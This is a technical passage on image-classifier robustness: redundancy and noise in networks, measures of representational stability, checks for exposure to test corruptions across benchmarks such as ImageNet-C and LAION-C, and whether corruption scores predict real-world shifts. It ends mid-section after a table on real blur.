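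$$I_N=\frac{1}{\dfrac{1}{cN}+\dfrac{1}{I_\infty}}$$

Here c is the information each neuron would add if there were no limit, and I∞ is the limit. This is the reciprocal of the averaging formula, with c = 1/t² and I∞ = 1/s². Information at first grows in proportion to N. It reaches half the limit at N = I∞/c and 95% of the limit at 19 times that many neurons.

Only noise that looks like a change in the stimulus sets such a limit. If noise makes all neurons fire more, but a change of stimulus makes half of them fire more and half fire less, a decoder can subtract the noise. It can't subtract noise that enters with the input, because that noise follows the same route as the signal. According to *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, such noise "cannot be averaged away by adding more cortical neurons". Kanitscheider, Coen Cagli and Pouget (2015), in *Origin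 of information-limiting noise correlations*, also conclude that noise in the sense organs could have a major effect on how the cortex represents a stimulus.

Kafashan and colleagues recorded about 330 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of mice watching moving stripes. As they added neurons to the analysis, information grew more and more slowly. When they shuffled the repeated trials separately for each neuron, which removes the shared noise, information grew linearly. They estimated that tens of thousands of neurons, out of hundreds of thousands in that area, hold 95% of the information.

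Researchers now disagree about whether there is a hard limit on the information that neurons in the mouse can encode. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, analysed recordings of 17,631 to 21,469 neurons per mouse and found a redundant code without a limit. In one mouse, their fitted curve implies that doubling the number of neurons multiplies the information by about 1.4. But their theory deliberately leaves out the limit on how much information the eye supplies.

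For an image classifier, that input limit is certain and easy to calculate. Suppose a classifier has to tell apart two known, equally likely pictures a distance D apart in pixel space. After Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to each pixel, even the best possible method errs with probability Φ(−D/2σ), which is 2.3% for D = 1 and σ = 0.25. Adding hidden units cannot lower this minimum, because they all receive the same noisy pixels. Extra units can help only if the network's error rate is above the minimum, as it usually is in real networks.

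### Units that read different parts of the picture

Extra units protect a network if they get the same information from different places. Suppose four parts of an object each give enough evidence to identify it, and the classifier needs evidence from more than half of its units. One network has four units that all read the same part, and another has four units that each read a different part. If a patch hides one part at random, the first network loses all its evidence in a quarter of cases, while the second always keeps three quarters of its evidence and still identifies the object.

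If the patch hides three of the four parts, the copies do better. They still succeed in the one case in four where their part is visible, while the spread-out units keep only a quarter of the evidence and always fail. Spreading units out therefore helps against small occluders but can hurt against large ones, unless the classifier adjusts how much evidence it requires.

A single linear unit could also add up all four parts, so this protection doesn't always require more units. Separate units help when the occluder adds misleading evidence. A white patch might contribute −5 to a single linear unit's sum, outweighing the +3 from the visible parts. If each part has its own unit with an output limited to between −1 and 1, the patch can subtract at most 1 and the total stays positive.

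The same reasoning applies to spatial frequencies. Blur removes fine stripes but leaves broad shapes, so a network with separate units for texture and outline can still recognise the object from its outline. If all its units respond to texture, the blur affects them all.

The subset test can't distinguish these cases on clean pictures. Two units that respond to the top and bottom of a complete digit may be as predictable from each other as two exact copies. The two pairs behave differently only when something covers the top.

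### Input noise and parameter noise

Redundancy may protect against noise inside the network even where it does nothing against noise in the picture. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, separate the two mathematically for networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinear function. Such a network computes W₂W₁x, where W₁ contains the incoming weights of the hidden units and W₂ the outgoing ones. Input noise of variance σ² adds to the average loss (half the squared error)

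$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\lVert W_2W_1\rVert^2$$

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. Only the product W₂W₁ matters, and copying hidden units as in the earlier 48-unit network doesn't change it.

For random changes to the weights themselves, known as parameter noise, the added loss depends on the two layers separately. With suitably scaled noise, it is proportional to

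$$\lVert W_1X\rVert^2+\lVert W_2\rVert^2$$

where X contains the training pictures. Suppose the network has k copies of every hidden unit, with outgoing weights divided by k. Each copy has private noise in its incoming weights, which averages out, so the second term shrinks to 1/k of its size. But each copy also brings a new set of noisy outgoing weights, so the first term becomes k times as large. If the terms start out equal, doubling the units raises their sum from 2 to 2.5. Even for parameter noise, then, copies help only when the noise is mainly in the incoming weights. (This leaves out a smaller term, from both layers' noise multiplied together, which also grows with the number of units.)

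Braun and colleagues checked these results on nonlinear networks with 1,024 hidden units, trained on MNIST from eight random starts. They altered each trained network in four ways that preserve its answers on clean pictures.

| Change to the network | Effect on errors under input noise | Effect on errors under parameter noise |
|---|---|---|
| Copy units and halve their outgoing weights | none | more errors |
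| Add units with outgoing weights of zero | none | more errors |
| Scale incoming weights up and outgoing weights down, or the reverse | none | more errors |
| Change weights in input directions the training pictures never use | more errors | none |

Of the three changes that increased errors under parameter noise, copying did the least harm because some of the noise averaged out. Adding units with zero outgoing weights did harm because noise made those weights nonzero, which let irrelevant activations reach the output. The last row shows the problem described earlier for MNIST's black corner pixels, where noise enters through weights that training never adjusted.

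They also altered one network so that its activations for 1,024 training pictures formed an image of two elephants, without changing the label it predicted for any training picture. The mathematics of linear networks also shows that many different representations withstand input noise equally well. A network's accuracy on noisy pictures is therefore no evidence that its representation is redundant.

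### Experiments on redundancy and robustness together

The most direct evidence for redundancy comes from adversarial training. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) counts a network's redundant feature maps (the outputs of its filters) by grouping those with a similarity above 0.95. More robust adversarially trained networks had more redundant maps, especially among large networks. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* also found more redundancy in an adversarially trained network than in an ordinary one.

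This is a correlation, and redundancy may be the result rather than the cause. Adversarial training discourages a network from using fragile features. If fewer usable features remain for the same number of units, more units will measure the same thing, whether or not the overlap helps.

In *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020) came closer to intervening on redundancy directly, and their result suggests that less redundancy can make a network more robust. They trained MNIST networks with a penalty that made the variance of the activations along the nth direction proportional to 1/n. This slow decline spreads the variance over many more directions than usual, so the units overlap less. A network with 2,000 hidden units trained this way withstood adversarial attacks much better than an ordinary one.

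Less overlap isn't always better. When Nassar and colleagues removed all correlation between the units of a middle layer, the network became less robust. They also trained networks with a penalty on how steeply the loss changes with the input, and these were robust without the 1/n pattern. Most of these tests used adversarial attacks, but under white noise, the convolutional networks trained with the 1/n penalty did better than those trained with the steepness penalty.

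*Unit Impulse Response as an Explainer of Redundancy* (2019) compares a small convolutional network, LeNet-5, with an overparameterised version and finds more redundancy in the larger one. It disturbs the networks by shuffling the channels or pixels that enter a layer, so it provides little evidence about Gaussian noise or occlusion.

An experimenter can test the idea directly by running the subset test on corrupted pictures. For each subset size, they fit a new linear output layer on clean pictures and plot its accuracy on clean and corrupted pictures. If surplus units average out noise, corrupted accuracy should keep rising with subset size after clean accuracy has levelled off. If the units share their noise, both curves should level off at about the same subset size.

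The direct test suggested for pruned networks also works for units. It compares random sets of 24 units from a trained 64-unit network with a complete 24-unit network on the same noisy digits. If the random sets do better, averaging over more units can't explain the difference.

### Measuring stability

To measure how stable a representation is, the tester records the activations z(x) of one layer for a clean picture and z(x′) for its corrupted version. The distance between them means little by itself. Copying every unit makes it √2 times as large, though the network does nothing new. Dividing by the typical distance between classes removes this effect:

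$$r=\frac{\text{average of }\lVert z(x')-z(x)\rVert}{\text{average of }\lVert \mu_a-\mu_b\rVert}$$

Here μ_a and μ_b are the average clean activations of two different classes. The numerator averages over pictures and the denominator over pairs of classes.

*The Neuromorphic Supremacy* (Tsybina, Tyukin and colleagues, 2026) reports the smallest distance between classes as well as the average, because an average over pairs of classes can hide two that have nearly merged. With impulse noise at a level of 0.3, the distance between classes averaged 0.73 for a vision transformer trained on clean black-and-white digits, but the closest two were only 0.35 apart, and the model's accuracy was about 43%.

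They also measure how far each class average moves under corruption, which can understate the damage to individual pictures. If noise pushes half the pictures of a class one way and half the other, the average does not move. Conversely, a change in brightness may shift all the classes together without bringing any two closer. That shift can cause errors in a frozen network, but an adapting network can easily correct for it.

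A classifier can have a high r and still make few errors, because most of the movement may be in directions that don't bring an image closer to another class. Suppose the averages of two classes are 10 apart in a layer of 400 units, and noise moves each activation independently by about 1. The total movement is about √400 = 20, so r is about 2. But the movement along the line between the two averages is typically only about 1, and the halfway point is 5 away, so the classifier will almost never confuse the two classes. Movement along the lines between class averages is therefore a better measure of the risk of errors.

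Networks that add their own random noise produce different activations each time they process the same clean picture. The tester should therefore use the difference between two such runs as the baseline for judging how far corruption moves the activations. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (Dapello, Feather and colleagues, 2021) compared these networks with adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training kept the activations for slightly altered versions of a picture close together. In the networks with built-in noise, these activations spread out widely, but for small changes they overlapped with the activations for the clean picture, so the network was still robust.

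A linear probe measures whether the class information is still usable. The tester trains a linear classifier on activations from clean pictures, then applies it to activations from new pictures, both clean and corrupted. A second probe, trained on activations from corrupted pictures, helps explain any drop in accuracy. Suppose the first probe scores 95% on clean pictures and 60% on corrupted ones. If the second scores 90% on corrupted pictures, most of the information is still there but is encoded differently. If it scores only 62%, the corruption has destroyed much of the information or left it in a form that a linear classifier can't use. All versions of a picture must go into the same set, either training or test, or the second probe may recognise individual pictures instead of classes.

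Probes need to be fitted to each network separately. Braun and colleagues gradually changed the weights of a linear network while keeping its output the same, and a decoder fitted to the original hidden layer soon failed. So if a probe fitted to one network fails on another, that is not evidence that the representations are unstable.

Similarity indices reduce the comparison of two representations to one number, so each misses some differences. Representational similarity analysis calculates how similar the activations are for every pair of pictures, then compares the resulting tables. If a corruption rotated all the activations in the same way, the tables would match, but the network could still misclassify every picture because its output layer wouldn't rotate with them. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular index, also ignores such rotations, as well as any shift or rescaling of the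 activations that is the same for every picture.

Another common index is the R² of a linear regression from one representation to another. Braun and colleagues found that this R² depended more on the kind of solution a network had reached than on whether the two networks computed the same function. It also depends on the direction of the regression, because a rich representation can predict a simple one better than the reverse. These indices are mainly useful for comparing networks whose units don't correspond. When the same network processes clean and corrupted pictures, each unit corresponds to itself, so direct distances and probes are more informative.

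A representation can also be stable because it leaves out useful detail. Suppose a network records only the rough outline of a bird. Its activations barely change under noise, and it can still tell a heron from a sparrow, but it can't tell two species of sparrow apart even in clean images. A tester who reports only r, averaged over all pairs of birds, would rate it highly. Probe accuracy on clean images and the smallest distance between classes would both reveal the missing detail.

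## Checking whether the model was trained on the test corruptions

A network of any width can have a representation that is stable under noise simply because it was trained on noisy pictures. Suppose two classifiers both score 60% on blurred photographs. The first was trained only on sharp pictures, so its score measures how well it handles a corruption that was not in its training data. The second was trained on thousands of blurred pictures, so its score measures how well it learned that kind of blur, and is much weaker evidence of how it would handle fog or glare. Developers may train a network on a test corruption deliberately, or unknowingly because similar pictures were already in the training set.

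### Training on noise

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues trained copies of a ResNet-50 from scratch on photographs in 16 everyday classes, each copy with one kind of distortion at a range of strengths. Wherever there were human scores to compare, the networks beat people on the distortion they had trained on. But although people can hardly tell salt-and-pepper noise from uniform noise, a network trained on the first performed at chance on the second, and the reverse was almost as bad.

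Training on more distortions did not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks on eight kinds of distortion each, leaving out a different one of the two noises each time. Both networks did well on the eight they were trained on but scored only 11% to 14% on the noise left out. Guessing would score about 6%, and a network specialised for that noise scores over 70%. The uniform-noise pictures were also grey and low in contrast, and that combination may have made them harder, but the network trained with uniform noise also failed on the other noise.

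Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, got much better results from training with noise. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further, adding Gaussian noise to half the pictures in each batch. They tuned σ and found that about 0.5 worked best, which is stronger noise than ImageNet-C's severity 5. The table gives percentage accuracy. The last column can be calculated from the two before it, since three of the 15 corruption types are noise.

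| Further training | Clean | All 15 types | The 12 other types | The 3 noise types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 | 27 |
| Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C's five levels | 76.1 | 49.2 | 45.2 | 65 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 | 59 |
| Learned noise | 76.1 | 50.4 | 47.0 | 64 |

Training with σ = 0.5 raised accuracy by about 32 points on the noise types and 4.8 points on the others. Noise accounts for over 60% of the rise in the overall score, so anyone who saw only that score would overestimate how much the training helps with blur or fog. The 4.8 points are still a real benefit on corruptions that the training did not include. Training on the exact noise levels of the test gave the best result on noise and a smaller benefit on the other types.

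Rusak and colleagues point out that Geirhos and colleagues used far stronger distortions. Geirhos and colleagues also emphasise transfer from one severe noise to another, while Rusak and colleagues emphasise transfer from noise to blur, weather and digital effects, so both findings can be right.

In their tables, Rusak and colleagues bracket a score if the network was trained on one of the test corruptions. This is good practice, but it requires a judgement about what counts as the same corruption. The learned noise in the last row comes from a small second network, which searches for noise that misleads the classifier and can make neighbouring pixels vary together. They did not bracket this score because they considered the learned noise different enough from the test noise. But training on it improved accuracy over training on plain Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5 only for the noise types, so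 the overall score needs the same caution as a bracketed one.

### What a network learns from heavy noise

A network may learn something very simple when its training noise is heavy enough. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) replaced each pixel of the training pictures, with probability p, by a random grey value, and kept the correct labels. They used MNIST and two similar datasets, one of clothing and one of Japanese characters. Fully connected networks trained with 80% of the pixels replaced still classified about 70% or more of the clean test pictures correctly on all three datasets.

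They explain this by analysing infinitely wide networks trained on pictures that are almost pure noise. Apart from random fluctuations, such a network chooses the class

$$i^*=\arg\max_i\ \frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}x_k\big(\bar x_k^{\,i}-\bar x_k\big)$$

where x_k is pixel k of the test picture, x̄ₖⁱ is that pixel's average over the clean training pictures of class i, and x̄ₖ is its average over all classes. The network compares the test picture with one average picture, or centroid, per class and picks the best match. The rule is the same for any depth and for many activation functions and kinds of noise.

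The network never sees a clean picture, but averaging recovers the centroids. Suppose a pixel is white in every 4 and black in every other digit, and noise replaces 90% of all pixels. On average, the pixel is then 0.1 brighter in the 4s than elsewhere. Averaging over the 5,421 training pictures per class in the MNIST experiment leaves random variation of only about 0.004, so the difference is easy to detect. More generally, the signal-to-noise ratio grows in proportion to

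$$(1-p)^2\,d\,\frac{N}{C}$$

for N training pictures and C classes. Raising p from 90% to 95% cuts it to a quarter, and four times as many pictures are needed to make up for that.

Tahmassebpur and colleagues tested the prediction on networks with 2,048 units per layer. It closely matched the networks' behaviour when noise replaced more than about 90% of the pixels, but with less noise the networks began to depart from the centroid rule. Accuracy also depends on whether the class averages look different. Centred digits have distinctive averages, but the average of thousands of bird photographs is mostly a blur, so the rule would presumably do badly on ImageNet.

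This result matters for claims about surplus capacity because, on MNIST, the centroid rule needs only ten templates of 784 numbers, which a network with no hidden layer can store. A very wide network that still works after such training may be doing nothing more complex, so its accuracy isn't evidence of a rich internal representation.

They also corrupted the MNIST test pictures and found that accuracy at each test level was highest when the training level was about the same. When the test level was unknown, replacing 65% of the training pixels gave the best average over all test levels from 0% to 100%. That average gives pure noise as much weight as a clean picture, so the best training level for a real camera would probably be lower.

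### Augmentations that resemble the test

Most developers randomly alter their training pictures, for example by shifting or recolouring them, which is called data augmentation. They usually leave out the test corruptions, but Mintun, Kirillov and Xie show in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that this isn't enough. Several shifted copies of a picture laid over each other look much like motion blur. Networks trained on such overlays made far fewer errors on motion-blurred pictures, while augmentations that changed only the colours didn't help.

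To measure the resemblance, they describe each alteration t by its average effect on the last hidden layer of a network trained with only standard augmentation:

$$f(t)=\mathbb E_x\big[g(t(x))-g(x)\big]$$

Here g(x) is the layer's activations for picture x. The minimal sample distance between a set A of sampled augmentations and a corruption type is then

$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb E_c[f(c)]\big\rVert$$

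where the average runs over random versions c of the corruption. For CIFAR-10, Mintun and colleagues used 100 pictures, 100 versions of each corruption and 100,000 sampled augmentations.

The formula uses the nearest augmentation rather than the average one because a few training examples similar to the corruption can be enough to keep the error low. In networks trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the mixture contained almost no impulse noise. The distance between the averages grew steadily over the same range, so it predicted the error poorly.

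They then trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine basic augmentations. For 12 of CIFAR-10-C's 15 corruption types, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. The measure clearly failed for brightness, perhaps because a single property of the whole picture is hard to capture in these features. It also picked up less obvious similarities, such as the one between glass blur and Patch Gaussian, which adds noise inside a square patch. The two are probably close because glass blur shuffles pixels at random.

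These correlations suggest that some methods do well on ImageNet-C because their augmentations happen to resemble its corruptions. To test this, Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar, usually written with a bar over the C. They made 30 new corruptions and kept the ten farthest from ImageNet-C in their feature space, including sparkles, a checkerboard of blanked-out squares and ripples like light through water. They set the strengths so that a network trained with standard augmentation made about as many errors on the new corruptions as on ImageNet-C. The table gives percentage error for ResNet-50 networks. The last column gives the improvement over standard augmentation on the new corruptions as a share of the improvement on the old ones.

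| Augmentation | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard only | 58.1 | 57.7 | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 65% |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 58% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 55% |
| Learned noise (Rusak and colleagues) | 48.8 | 53.9 | 41% |
| Stylised pictures | 52.4 | 55.8 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 13% |

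Patch Gaussian and AugMix, which blends several altered copies of a picture, perform equally well on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, AugMix keeps more than half of its advantage, while Patch Gaussian loses nearly all of its own. The rise in error can mislead when read alone. AutoAugment has the smallest rise (0.7 points), partly because it had gained so little on ImageNet-C. The comparison is less exact for the learned noise and the two DeepAugment rows, because those networks were trained with different settings.

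The new corruptions don't seem to be harder in general. Mintun and colleagues tested five networks whose robustness doesn't come mainly from augmentation, and the changes in error ranged from a 3.4-point fall to a 1.1-point rise. This is good evidence that the losses in the table occur because the new corruptions are less like the training data.

Ten corruption types are still very few. Without the checkerboard and one kind of noise, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for standard augmentation. That noise consists of scattered dark pixels and resembles impulse noise, so it probably shouldn't have counted as new.

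### Pictures collected from the web

A developer can list the augmentations used in training, but it is much harder to know what is in a set of hundreds of millions of web images, such as LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images. Two studies of CLIP, which learns from such collections, show how much the answer to whether a model has seen a type of test image depends on what counts as exposure, though both studies deal with drawings and paintings of objects rather than noise or blur.

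Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, used a CLIP model's features to find the nearest training picture to each test picture. About 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, had near-duplicates in the web dataset LAION-400M. They removed 8.3 million training pictures, so that no test drawing had a closer match in the web data than in ImageNet's training set, and trained CLIP again. Its accuracy on the drawings fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. They estimate that an ImageNet-trained network with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would score about 14% on the drawings.

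That seems to rule out exposure as the main explanation, but many other drawings remained in the training set. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to separate natural photographs from drawings, paintings and similar pictures. By a cautious count, a version of the collection without duplicates contained at least 16 million such pictures, or 7.9% of the total, and they still made up at least 6.4% after the earlier study's removals. When they trained CLIP on natural photographs alone, it did markedly worse on drawings and paintings. To find out whether a model was trained on blurred pictures, an evaluator should therefore look for blurred pictures of any kind, because removing copies of the test pictures would leave most blurred pictures in the training set.

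### LAION-C

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that the corruptions in ImageNet-C are no longer new to models trained on web data. They easily found pictures in LAION with similar noise, blur, weather and digital effects. A high score such as DINOv3's could therefore come from having seen similar corruptions in training. Their alternative benchmark uses six artificial distortions, each at five levels.

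| Distortion | What it does | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | replaces tiles with small photographs of similar colour | 4 × 4 tiles | 28 × 28 tiles |
| Glitched | shifts regions sideways and separates the colour channels | 4 regions | 20 regions |
| Vertical lines | redraws the picture in short, bent line segments | 224 columns | 60 columns |
| Geometric shapes | adds overlapping circles, squares and stars | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
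| Stickers | pastes on 16-pixel squares from other photographs | 100 squares | 1,200 squares |
| Luminance checkerboard | changes the brightness of cells in a 14 × 14 grid | by 50 steps | by 150 to 255 steps |

They applied these to 273 ImageNet validation pictures in each of 16 broad classes, producing 131,040 test pictures. They tested 58 vision models and two general models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Nineteen people also completed 11,400 trials in a darkened laboratory. In each trial, the person saw a picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a class.

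To check that the task was possible, Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a large vision transformer, ViT-H, on more than 336,000 training pictures with the same distortions. The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over the five levels, where guessing would give about 6%. "Best model" means the best of the 18 models with detailed published scores.

| | Average person | Best person | Best model | ViT-H before fine-tuning | ViT-H after |
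|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| All six | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | 57.3 | 87.7 |

The best models roughly match the best people on the first three distortions and beat them easily on the others. GPT-4o scored 54.1% overall, Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2% and a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet 19.9%. Each person saw only two of the distortions, so the "best person" in the table combines scores from several people. About six people saw each distortion, and taking the highest of their scores, each based on 300 pictures, slightly overstates human accuracy.

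The models' lead on shapes and stickers may not mean that they recognise covered objects better. On average, these distortions hide between 62% and 93% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect the models use whatever background remains visible. For example, a model could identify a hidden boat from the sea around it.

The fine-tuning figures for shapes and stickers are also uncertain. The paper's results for each level imply averages before fine-tuning of about 12% for shapes and 45% for stickers, but its main table gives 64.4% and 24.6%. For mosaic and vertical lines, the results for each level agree with the table.

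### Whether LAION-C is newer or only harder

Li and colleagues infer that LAION-C is further from the training data than ImageNet-C because models score well on ImageNet-C and much worse on LAION-C. But scores also fall when a corruption is stronger, and the team chose LAION-C's corruption strengths so that either people or a standard vision transformer could only guess at the highest level. Gaussian noise with σ = 2 would also be harder than anything in ImageNet-C, without being a new type of corruption. Mintun and colleagues avoided this problem by matching the difficulty of their old and new corruptions.

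The fine-tuning result is more informative. ViT-H gained about 30 points, so its earlier errors weren't all due to images losing the information needed to classify them. The missing control is the same experiment on ImageNet-C. If fine-tuning barely helped ViT-H there, that would support the idea that it had already been trained on those corruptions.

Their third piece of evidence is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two collections of pictures by the features an encoder network gives them:

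$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here μ is the average feature vector of a collection, Σ is its covariance matrix and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

These numbers depend on the encoder, here a CLIP model. An encoder that is insensitive to blur gives blurred and sharp pictures similar features, so the distance will be small whether or not the training collection contains blurred pictures. Repeating the calculation with an encoder trained only on clean photographs would show how much this matters. The distance from LAION to the uncorrupted test pictures would also be a useful baseline, since part of both figures must come from differences in subject matter.

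FID also compares whole collections, although Mintun and colleagues found that a few close examples can be enough. Suppose a single feature averages 0 for sharp pictures and 10 for blurred ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. If a training set has only sharp pictures, its FID from a blurred test set is 100. If 1% of the training pictures are blurred, the FID is still 98, yet a collection of 400 million would then contain 4 million blurred pictures, which is plenty to learn from.

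It is still plausible that these distortions are rarer on the web than blur, because Li and colleagues designed them to be. They can't be entirely absent, since photo mosaics and "glitch art" are both established styles online.

ImageNet-C and LAION-C also rank models more similarly than the argument suggests. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, Kendall's rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.66, so the benchmarks put about 83% of model pairs in the same order, ignoring ties. Even if these models were trained on corruptions like ImageNet-C's, their ImageNet-C scores still give a fair idea of which will do better on LAION-C.

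### When exposure is what the user wants

Training on the expected corruptions is a legitimate way to make a classifier robust. If a factory camera always produces the same grain, it makes sense to train on pictures with that grain and test on new pictures with it. The specialised networks of Geirhos and colleagues beat people when trained and tested on the same type of corruption. Leaving the grainy pictures out of training to make the test "fair" would give a worse classifier and a less relevant score.

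The same score is a poor basis for claims about conditions nobody planned for. A hospital's new scanner or a dust storm on the road may produce images unlike any in the training set. Geirhos and colleagues point out that possible distortions are unlimited, so nobody can train on all of them. When a model may face such conditions, its scores on corruptions absent from its training matter most.

Mintun and colleagues suspect that networks can memorise rare training examples, and a wider network may do this more easily. If so, a wide network could do better under noise than a narrow one even if both trained on the same web pictures, because the wide one learned more from the few noisy pictures among them. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to repeat the comparison without noisy pictures in the training set.

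### Checks an evaluator can make

The evaluator can start by listing every augmentation in the training code and calculating its minimal sample distance to each test corruption. The features used to calculate this distance should come from a network trained with only standard augmentation, as in Mintun and colleagues' work. Scores on corruptions that are a small distance from any training augmentation belong in brackets.

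Nearest-neighbour search is good at finding copies of the test pictures in web data, but given a blurred picture of a bird, it may rank a sharp photograph of the same bird above a blurred photograph of a car. A detector for the corruption itself is better suited to finding corrupted pictures. Mayilvahanan and colleagues hand-labelled 19,000 random pictures from the collection to train and check their detector for drawings, and set it so that 98% of its detections were correct on a validation sample. Such a strict detector misses many cases, so its count is a reasonable lower limit on exposure.

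A corruption can be missing from a small sample of the training data but present in the rest. If 10,000 random pictures include no blurred ones, the true share could still be as high as 0.03% (at 95% confidence), which is 120,000 pictures in a collection of 400 million. If the developer won't release the training data, the evaluator should report the model's exposure to the corruption as unknown.

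Anyone who can retrain the model can test exposure directly by leaving a whole family of corruptions out of training and comparing the scores with and without it. Leaving out only Gaussian noise achieves little if speckle noise stays in. When Rusak and colleagues trained a network on speckle noise, one of ImageNet-C's four extra types, its accuracy on the 15 scored types rose from 39.2% to 46.4%. Mintun and colleagues warn that the extra types are too similar to the scored ones to show whether a method generalises. They recommend tuning on some corruption types and using a dissimilar set for the final test.

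An evaluator can check this without retraining by running the model and a baseline with the same design and standard training on an older and a newer benchmark, such as ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar. If the model improves on the baseline by 10 points on ImageNet-C and 8 on ImageNet-C-bar, it has probably learned something general, but if the second gain is only 1 point, it has probably learned corruptions like those in ImageNet-C. The comparison works best when the baseline has similar accuracy on both benchmarks.

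New benchmarks also become less useful once models have trained on them. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on LAION-C except for analysis, but its images are public and a future web dataset may include them. When a lot depends on the result, an evaluator can write a few new corruptions, match their difficulty on the baseline and keep them private until the test.

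## Judging what a corruption score predicts

Even a private set of new corruptions consists of pictures altered on a computer, but people usually want the score to predict something else, such as accuracy on next month's photographs, in a real snowstorm or against an attacker. The evidence is much better for some of these predictions than for others. For example, scores on synthetic blur predict errors on photographs with real blur quite well, but a good average over many corruptions is a poor predictor of accuracy on an ordinary new collection of pictures.

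### New photographs with nothing added

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet networks in 213 conditions. One of their test sets was ImageNetV2, which contains new photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Ordinary networks all score lower on it than on the original test set, although people do about equally well on both.

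Clean accuracy predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, so Taori and colleagues remove its effect first. They fit a trend β to 78 networks with ordinary training and define a network's effective robustness as

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

where acc₁ is accuracy on the original pictures and acc₂ is accuracy on the new ones. Suppose the trend predicts 64% on the new pictures for a network that scores 76% on the old ones. If the network actually scores 66%, its effective robustness is 2 points.

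Among the networks with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness under image corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness under adversarial attacks. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation, so an average over corruptions is nearly useless for predicting effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

But there wasn't much variation to predict. Few networks more accurate than a ResNet-50 lie more than 1.5 points from the trend, and sampling error alone can reach half a point on ImageNetV2's 10,000 pictures. The pictures also have no particular fault, such as fog or blur. The weak correlation is good evidence against treating a corruption score as a measure of general robustness, but it doesn't show whether robustness to synthetic blur predicts robustness to real blur.

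*Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) seems to contradict this result. Across 21 networks, robustness to randomly assembled groups of corruptions had an average correlation of 0.69 to 0.79 with robustness on ImageNetV2. But the paper measures robustness as the drop from clean accuracy to accuracy on the corrupted or ImageNetV2 images. Both drops include the same clean accuracy, which can produce a correlation by itself. If the three accuracies were unrelated and varied equally, the two drops would still have a correlation of 0.5.

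Laugros and colleagues say their networks had comparable clean accuracies, which would reduce this problem. But the networks range from a ResNet-18 to a large ResNeXt trained on Instagram pictures, for which Taori and colleagues list clean accuracies of 69.8% and 84.2%. The lower correlation is therefore safer to rely on.

### Photographs with real blur

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) disputes the view that synthetic tests have little to do with real ones. The researchers collected 1,000 photographs from Flickr by searching for object names with the word "blurry", then compared errors on these with errors on ImageNet-C's four kinds of blur. The table gives percentage errors for a ResNet-50 in every row except the last, which uses a different network.

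| Training or network | Clean | Synthetic blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9 | 65 | 58.7 |
| Speckle noise | 24.2 | 62 | 56.9 |
| AugMix | 22.5 | 54 | 54.4 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3 | 55 | 54.2 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 24.2 | 45 | 51.7 |
| Adversarial training | 46.2 | 74 | 71.6 |
| ResNet-152, ordinary | 21.7 | 58 | 54.3 |

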